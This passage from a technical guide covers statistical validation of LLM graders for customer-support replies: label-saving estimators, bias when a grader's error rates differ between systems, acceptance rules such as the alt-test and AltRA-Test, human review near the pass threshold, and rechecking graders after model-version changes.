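In the paper's example, *n*\* is 200, *N* is 2,000 and ρ² is 0.70, so the developer needs 65 expert scores instead of 200. If expert scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, both sample sizes give an interval of about ±0.17 points. Scoring more cases with the grader would reduce the 65 only slightly, because the number of expert scores needed can't fall below *n*\* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

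The saving depends heavily on the correlation. With the same *n*\* and *N*:

| Correlation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert scores needed | 184 | 154 | 108 | 65 | 42 |

A grader with a correlation of 0.5, which may sound respectable, saves less than a quarter of the labels.

The developer can save a few more labels by labelling fewer cases where the grader predicts well. The paper gives an example with two strata of 500 cases, where ρ² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match 200 expert scores, the best plan needs 94 labels, 33 from the well-predicted stratum and 61 from the other. Sampling both strata at the same rate would take about 101. The paper instead compares the best plan with one that needs 195, but that plan takes most of its labels from the stratum where they are least useful.

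Both calculations need an estimate of ρ² from a pilot, and that estimate may be too high. If the developer plans for 0.70 and the real value is 0.50, the 65 labels give only the precision of about 126 expert scores instead of 200. Planning with a low value is safer. The formula also treats the experts' scores as the standard and does not account for experts who are inconsistent or disagree. It applies only to the overall mean, so a company that also wants a precise estimate for intermediate replies has to repeat the calculation for that group alone.

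### When the mix of cases changes

A developer can sometimes reuse human labels from one batch of replies for the next, depending on what has changed and which correction they use.

Suppose only the true pass rate has changed. The grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 45% of an old batch in which experts passed 25%, which is 20 points too high. On a new batch with a true rate of 50%, it passes 60%. The difference estimator subtracts the old 20 points and gives 40%. The sensitivity-specificity formula gives the correct 50%, because the grader passes good and bad replies at the same rates as before. Lee and colleagues emphasise this advantage and confirm it in simulations.

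The formula fails, however, if the grader's error rates themselves change, which can happen even when the grader treats each kind of reply exactly as before. Suppose it passes 98% of clearly good replies and 70% of replies that only just deserve to pass. If 90% of the good replies are clear, its sensitivity is

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.952.

If only half are clear, it is

0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.84.

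The table shows how this affects two equally good assistants if the specificity is 0.9 for both and the developer has labels only for the old one.

| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Good replies that are clear | 90% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.952 | 0.84 |
| Grader's pass rate | 78.2% | 69.2% |
| Rate corrected with the old assistant's labels | 80.0% | 69.5% |

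The correction works for the old assistant and does almost nothing for the new one, which seems more than 10 points worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for this error. If the grader's real sensitivity and specificity on the new system differ from the old ones by Δ*q*₁ and Δ*q*₀, then

error = [θ × Δ*q*₁ − (1 − θ) × Δ*q*₀]/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1),

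where θ is the new system's true pass rate and the denominator uses the old system's values. Here it gives 0.8 × (−0.112)/0.852, or about −10.5 points. The less accurate the grader, the smaller the denominator and the larger the error.

Fiedler found a severe case among biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The grader, Mistral Large, judged whether the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, led to the right answer, without seeing the answer each had chosen. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with labels from Qwen alone made the error much larger, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference. The correction failed because the grader had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct solutions but only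 75% of Gemma's.

Comparing raw scores is not a safe alternative. If the grader's error rates are the same for two versions of a system, the difference between their raw scores is smaller than the true difference by a known factor. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so the developer divides the observed difference by 0.85 to estimate the true one. If the error rates differ between the versions, no single factor can correct the difference.

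High agreement with people offers little protection either. In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests on raw grader scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect. One likely reason is that a precise grader's scores contain little random noise, so even a small difference in how it treats two systems can be statistically significant.

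### Correcting within strata or labelling each system

One remedy is to estimate the sensitivity and specificity separately for each kind of case, correct each group's pass rate, and combine the results according to the new mix. In the example, suppose the new assistant's 1,000 replies divide into 500 clear and 500 borderline ones, and experts would pass 400 of each. The grader passes 402 of the clear replies and 290 of the borderline ones:

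clear: (0.804 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.98 + 0.9 − 1) = 80%

borderline: (0.580 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.9 − 1) = 80%

The combined rate is 80%, as it should be. But the developer has to sort every reply into a group, including those no expert has seen, so the groups must be based on something the developer can observe. Lee and colleagues suggest reply length, and disagreement between two graders is another possibility. If such a feature only partly separates clear replies from borderline ones, some of the error will remain. Each group also needs enough labelled passes and failures, and the borderline group needs the most because the grader is least accurate there.

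The more dependable remedy is to label a fresh random sample from every system in the comparison and apply the difference estimator or PPI++ to each system separately. The grader's error rates can then differ between systems without biasing the result. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the gap at about 14 points when the true gap was 4.8, and its interval still missed the true value. The study randomly split the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets only once, so part of that error may be chance. Even with separate labels, the sensitivity-specificity formula could not establish which system was ahead, because its interval for the gap ran from −64 to +53 points.

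A developer who wants to avoid the extra labels can first check whether the grader's error rates are similar on both systems. Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each system, with a confidence interval for the difference. If the interval excludes zero, there is good reason not to share labels, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On the mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate. Yet with Mistral Large as the grader and labels from Qwen alone, the corrected results put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

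Comparing two systems also takes more labels per system than measuring one. If each system's average has an interval of ±0.17 points and the errors are independent, the interval for the difference is ±0.24 points. Narrowing it to ±0.17 takes twice as many labels per system. Having experts score both systems' replies to the same customer questions can reduce that number, because differences in question difficulty then largely cancel out.

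## Deciding whether to use the grader, reporting it and rechecking it

It is best to set the rule for accepting a grader before looking at the held-out results, because afterwards it is easy to find some measure on which the grader does well. The common rules compare the grader with people over the whole set of cases, so a grader can satisfy any of them and still make many mistakes on intermediate replies.

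### Fixed cut-offs

The simplest rule is to set a minimum for one measure. By a long-standing convention in automated essay scoring, a grader is acceptable if its QWK with human scores is at least 0.70. The usual argument is that, at a correlation of 0.70, one set of scores explains about half the variance in the other.

Suppose experts score an assistant's replies from 1 to 6, and each score goes to one-sixth of the replies. A grader gives a 4 to every reply the experts scored 3 and a 3 to every reply they scored 4, but matches them on the rest. Its QWK is 0.94. Yet if replies need at least a 4 to pass, the grader makes the wrong pass/fail decision on every reply the experts scored 3 or 4, which is a third of all replies.

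A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for how well people agree. A QWK of 0.70 is poor if two experts reach 0.90, but a grader is unlikely to reach 0.70 if the experts barely agree, as with the physics essays described earlier.

### Closeness to human-human agreement

*Judge's Verdict*, an NVIDIA benchmark, sets its standard by the people who did the labelling. Three annotators scored 1,994 answers as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and 54 language models scored the same answers. A model first needs a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average. The second step takes the model's average kappa with the three annotators and calculates

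*z* = (κ − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between annotators. A model with a *z* between −1 and 1 counts as human-like.

Of the 54 models, 36 passed the first step and 27 passed the second. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.818 but failed the second step because its kappa was only 0.728. Four of the 27 had a *z* above 1, meaning they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another.

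The rule's weak point is σ, because three annotators give only three pairs from which to estimate it. If the pairs' kappas are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, σ is 0.008, and a grader with a kappa of 0.785 fails. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, σ is 0.08, and a grader with a kappa of 0.73 passes. The rule is therefore more lenient when agreement varies more between pairs, even if the average is the same. The cut-off for *z* also matters, since raising it from 0.5 to 1.96 increases the number of accepted models from 18 to 33.

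The benchmark has only one intermediate level and does not report results by level, so a model may have passed mainly on the clear cases. Its researchers also warn that the unusually high agreement of four models could mean that they are more reliable than a single person, or that they ignore the subtleties that make people disagree on edge cases. Agreement figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

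### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test of whether a grader represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its members does. The test, which they shorten to alt-test, needs at least three annotators and works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each case, measure how far that annotator's score is from the other annotators' scores, and do the same for the grader. For numerical scores, the distance is the root mean square difference.
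3. Calculate the share of cases on which the grader is at least as close to the others as the annotator is, and the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the grader. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the grader's share is higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, for the grader's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct the results for the number of tests.
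6. Accept the grader if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three experts give a reply 3, 4 and 4, and the grader gives it a 4. If we set aside the first expert, the grader is closer to the other two, since it matches both and the first expert is a point away from them. If we set aside either of the other experts instead, the grader ties with that expert, since both gave a 4.

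Now suppose that over 100 replies the grader is closer than one of the experts on 25, the expert is closer on 35, and they tie on 40. The grader's share is 65% and the expert's is 75%. With an allowance of 0.2, the grader has to beat 55%. The test statistic is

*t* = (*d̄* − ε)/(*s*/√*n*),

where *d* is 1 if the expert is closer, −1 if the grader is closer and 0 for a tie, and *d̄* and *s* are its mean and standard deviation. Here *t* is (0.10 − 0.20)/0.077 = −1.3, which gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the grader fails. With the same percentages on 300 replies, the p-value is about 0.01. If the results for the other two experts are similar, the grader passes even after the correction.

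This grader was further from the group than the expert more often than it was closer, and it passed only because of the allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The test is therefore most lenient where human labels are most expensive, which in fields such as medicine is also where mistakes do the most harm. The choice of allowance can also decide the result. When the researchers varied it for four graders, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3 and failed below 0.05.

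In the main experiment, six models from 2024 graded ten datasets. On eight of the datasets, at least one model passed without scored examples in the prompt, and including four scored examples raised this to nine. Results also varied by criterion within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour, such as the number of colours, but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support for young people, every model passed on sensitivity, but on four of the other nine criteria, none did.

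**Rare scores count for little in this test.** In one set of news summaries, people gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency with the source. Mistral 7B passed on this criterion, although its scores on the dataset as a whole had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. It passed because it also gave mostly 5s, so its scores for the few flawed summaries hardly affected the result. The other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. The researchers propose giving more weight to cases with rare labels.

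**The test can also reward a middle score that no expert gave.** Suppose a grader gives a 3 to the earlier reply that four experts scored 1, 1, 6 and 6. The grader beats all four experts, because whichever one is set aside, the grader is closer to the remaining three than that expert is. This result follows from the distance measure. Calderon and colleagues prove that, under this measure, the ideal grader always gives the annotators' average. Developers should therefore leave such replies out of the test.

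The alt-test also requires the same people to score all the cases. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The method draws a random set of cases, takes three human scores for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one human score with the grader's and calculates alpha again. After many repetitions, the grader passes if it is clear that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if alpha among the humans is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha with the grader on the panel must stay above 0.56.

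In simulations with 100 cases, this test accepted 88% of graders that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On real data from 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed with the default prompt. Counting each model's best prompt raised this to 95, though some of the increase may be luck, since each model had up to five attempts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, so even a strong recent model cannot replace an annotator on every dataset.

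Because the allowance grows with human disagreement, a grader that answers at random can pass when human agreement (alpha) is below about 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. This makes it hard to run the test on borderline replies alone, because their scores are so similar that alpha may fall below 0.2 even if the experts are careful.

### A rule based on errors near the threshold

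A company that blocks every reply scored below 4 can instead set one limit on wrong passes among replies that experts score 3, and another on wrong fails among replies that experts score 4. The limits depend on how much harm each mistake does. If a blocked reply only goes to a support agent, the company can tolerate more wrong fails than wrong passes.

The upper end of the confidence interval, not just the measured error rate, should be below the limit. Suppose the company accepts at most 20% wrong passes at level 3. A grader that wrongly passes 9 of 92 level 3 replies has an error rate of 10%, and it is acceptable because the interval runs from about 5% to 18%. One that wrongly passes 15 has a rate of 16%, but its interval extends to about 25%, so the company should reject it or collect more labels. The company needs a similar number of level 4 replies for the other limit, so this rule takes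 more labels than the others.

Agreement between the experts shows whether the limits are realistic. If a second expert passes 25% of the replies that the first expert scored 3, even the second expert would fail a 20% limit. In that case, the company should improve the rubric or have people judge these replies.

The grader's error rate on dangerous replies needs its own limit, because an average over all levels can hide those errors. If a grader blocks all 100 replies that experts scored 1, we can be 95% confident only that it passes fewer than 3% of such replies. Showing with the same confidence that it passes fewer than 1% takes about 300 such replies without a mistake.

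### Limited uses and human review

A grader that fails one of these rules may still be useful. If it orders replies well but its scores are too harsh or too close together, the company can use it to choose which replies people read first. If it does well on only some criteria, it can score those while experts score the rest. For example, a grader might score the colour of skin lesions while a dermatologist scores their shape. The company should check on new cases that the grader works in this limited role.

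Recalibration may not make a grader accurate enough for automatic pass/fail decisions. In Sunkavalli's audit of essay graders, the most severe of the cheap graders wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a threshold of 600 out of 1,000 points. Correcting its average with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%. That left 26% of the decisions wrong, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the graders should make such decisions without people.

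People can instead review only the replies near the threshold. Suppose a company's grader gives these results for 1,000 replies, with the number of wrong decisions estimated from the held-out cases:

| Grader's score | Replies | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 4 |
| 3 | 150 | 45 |
| 4 | 200 | 50 |
| 5 | 300 | 12 |
| 6 | 200 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 113 |

Reviewing all the 3s and 4s means reading 350 replies, which takes about 29 hours at five minutes each. If the reviewers always make the right decision, they correct 95 of the 113 mistakes. Adding the 5s would take another 25 hours and correct only 12 more. A company that worries only about wrong passes could review just the 4s, which takes about 17 hours and corrects 50 of the 64 wrong passes.

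Reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudge 10% of the 350 replies in the band, 35 mistakes remain there and 18 remain outside it, so review cuts the total from 113 to 53. Reviewers should not see the grader's score. They should also check a few random replies outside the band, because the estimates for the 5s and 6s are based on few mistakes.

If a grader's scores are compressed, so that nearly every reply gets a 3 or 4, people doing this kind of review have to read nearly everything. Finer scores, such as an average of several runs, let them review a narrower band.

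### When a grader agrees with people for the wrong reason

None of these rules shows which features of a reply the grader responds to. For example, a scoring rule by Rangel and Davalos that used only essay length fell just short of the 0.70 cut-off for agreement. Agreement based on such features fails when a system writes long, fluent replies that are wrong.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested this with small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the formatting, the tone or the order of clauses. Others made the claim go further than its evidence by widening its scope (changing "in this basin" to "in all basins") or making it more certain (removing "may"). Three people independently judged whether each edit changed what the sentence claimed, and the researchers kept the edits whose intended effect a majority confirmed. This left 96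 harmless edits and 246 meaningful ones.

Seven graders scored how well each claim fitted its evidence. To compare them fairly, the researchers turned the scores into verdicts, setting each grader's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, verdicts stayed the same on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed on only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. The best grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of the meaningful edits, and Llama 4 Scout on 9.3%. Verdicts changed more often when an edit widened the scope (38.3%) than when it increased the certainty (26.2%).

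A grader that gives every claim the same verdict would not change its verdict after any edit, harmless or meaningful. This useless grader would therefore get a perfect score on tests that only measure unwanted reactions to length or formatting.

Most of the seven graders were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. A grader may also have detected a change too small to alter its verdict. The harmless edits excluded padding because the three annotators disagreed about whether the added words changed the claim.

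The same study shows that human labels can reflect these shortcuts too. A simple program that read only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, predicted 67.4% of the human votes between pairs of chatbot answers in MT-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. The voters may still have been right, since better answers may be longer. But a grader that matches 70% of such votes has shown little ability to judge anything beyond surface features. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the agreement of the best surface-only program next to the grader's.

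A developer can run a small version of the edit test by making one harmless and one serious edit to each of several good replies, having experts confirm the effect of each edit, and checking that the grader's score changes only for the serious ones. A serious edit can be small. For example, changing "You may be eligible for a refund" to "You are eligible for a refund" could create a false promise. The seven graders detected this kind of edit, the removal of a hedge, least often, at 21%.

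### What a validation report should contain

A validation report should let readers judge whether the results apply to their own use. The table uses invented figures to show what the support company might report.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Block replies scored below 4, with people reviewing all 3s and 4s |
| Source and mix of cases | Replies from version 3 of the assistant in October, with extra 3s and 4s, plus the sampling weights |
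| Held-out cases at each expert level, 1 to 6 | 12, 25, 48, 52, 38 and 25, for a total of 200 |
| Labelling method | Three support agents scored alone without seeing the grader's score, and the median is the expert score |
| Human-human agreement | QWK of 0.78 overall, and the share of 3s and 4s on which two experts made the same decision |
| Errors by level | The full table of expert and grader scores, with wrong passes and wrong fails at each level |
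| Bias | −0.2 (95% interval −0.3 to −0.1) |
| Slope | 0.71 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.78), with the reliability of the expert scores |
| Grader | Exact model version, full prompt, rubric, examples, decoding settings, number of runs and recalibration rule |
| Acceptance rule | The limits on errors, when the company set them, and how many graders and prompts it tried |

It is important to include the count at each level, which is easy to leave out. In this example, the 12 replies at level 1 are too few to show that the grader reliably blocks dangerous replies, whatever the overall figures are.

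A developer who uses the alt-test should also report the chosen allowance, the reason for it, and the share of annotators the grader beat. Calderon and colleagues recommend describing the annotators' expertise and training, because a grader can pass easily if the developer compares it with weak annotators. Publishing each annotator's scores lets others check whether the annotators were weak.

### Rechecking after a change

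Updating the model version alone can change a grader's scores considerably. In the essay audit, Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions on the same Portuguese essays.

| Old version | New version | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
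| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they followed no consistent direction. One Sonnet update made the scores more generous, and the next made them much harsher. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see a drop of 133 points even if its students wrote equally well. Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change, but agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five pairs.

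All the models ran on one company's platform, so the differences may come partly from the software that runs the models. The differences affect developers in the same way whatever their cause. Scores can also change when the model's name does not, so developers should use a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and still check it regularly.

The cheapest check uses an anchor set, a fixed group of outputs that the developer scores again with each version of the grader. Because both versions score the same outputs, differences in quality between outputs cancel out, and detecting a shift takes no new human labels. With 20 essays, a paired *t*-test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four largest shifts. The 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. Monitoring QWK was less effective, with a 77% chance of detecting even the 133-point shift with 20 essays, and a change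 in QWK does not show whether the grader has become harsher or more lenient.

For an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level, the number of anchors needed is roughly

*m* = 7.85 × (*s*/shift)²,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions' scores. If *s* is 0.6 points on the 1-to-6 scale and the company wants to detect a shift of 0.2, it needs about 70 replies. It should store the old version's scores, because the provider may withdraw the model. This happened to Sunkavalli with Sonnet 4 during the study.

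A test of the average can miss changes near the threshold. If a new version raises half of the 3s to a 4 and lowers the same number of 4s to a 3, the average stays the same while many decisions change. The anchor set should include plenty of borderline replies, and the developer should count how many cross the threshold in each direction. Some would cross even if the same version scored them twice, so the number that do is the baseline.

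If the scores have shifted, the developer needs human scores to recalibrate the new version. In the audit, the graders' average error (root mean square) was 191 points before correction. Correcting each grader's average reduced the error to 167 points with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30, and 160 with 100. Thirty essays gave nearly all of the improvement that 100 did, but most of the error remained because correcting an average cannot fix disagreements about particular essays. Some of the remaining error comes from the human scores.

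A new prompt needs the same check, then a new measurement on held-out cases. A new rubric may also require new expert scores, and it can change how severe a grader is. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, the graders' severity on the same essays changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the model. A correction learned with one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

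When the tested system changes, the old anchor set can't show whether the grader is still accurate, because its replies come from the old system. The grader's error rates may be very different on the new system's replies, as in Fiedler's biology test. The company needs expert scores for a sample of replies from each new version of its assistant, including extra replies that the grader scores 3 or 4.
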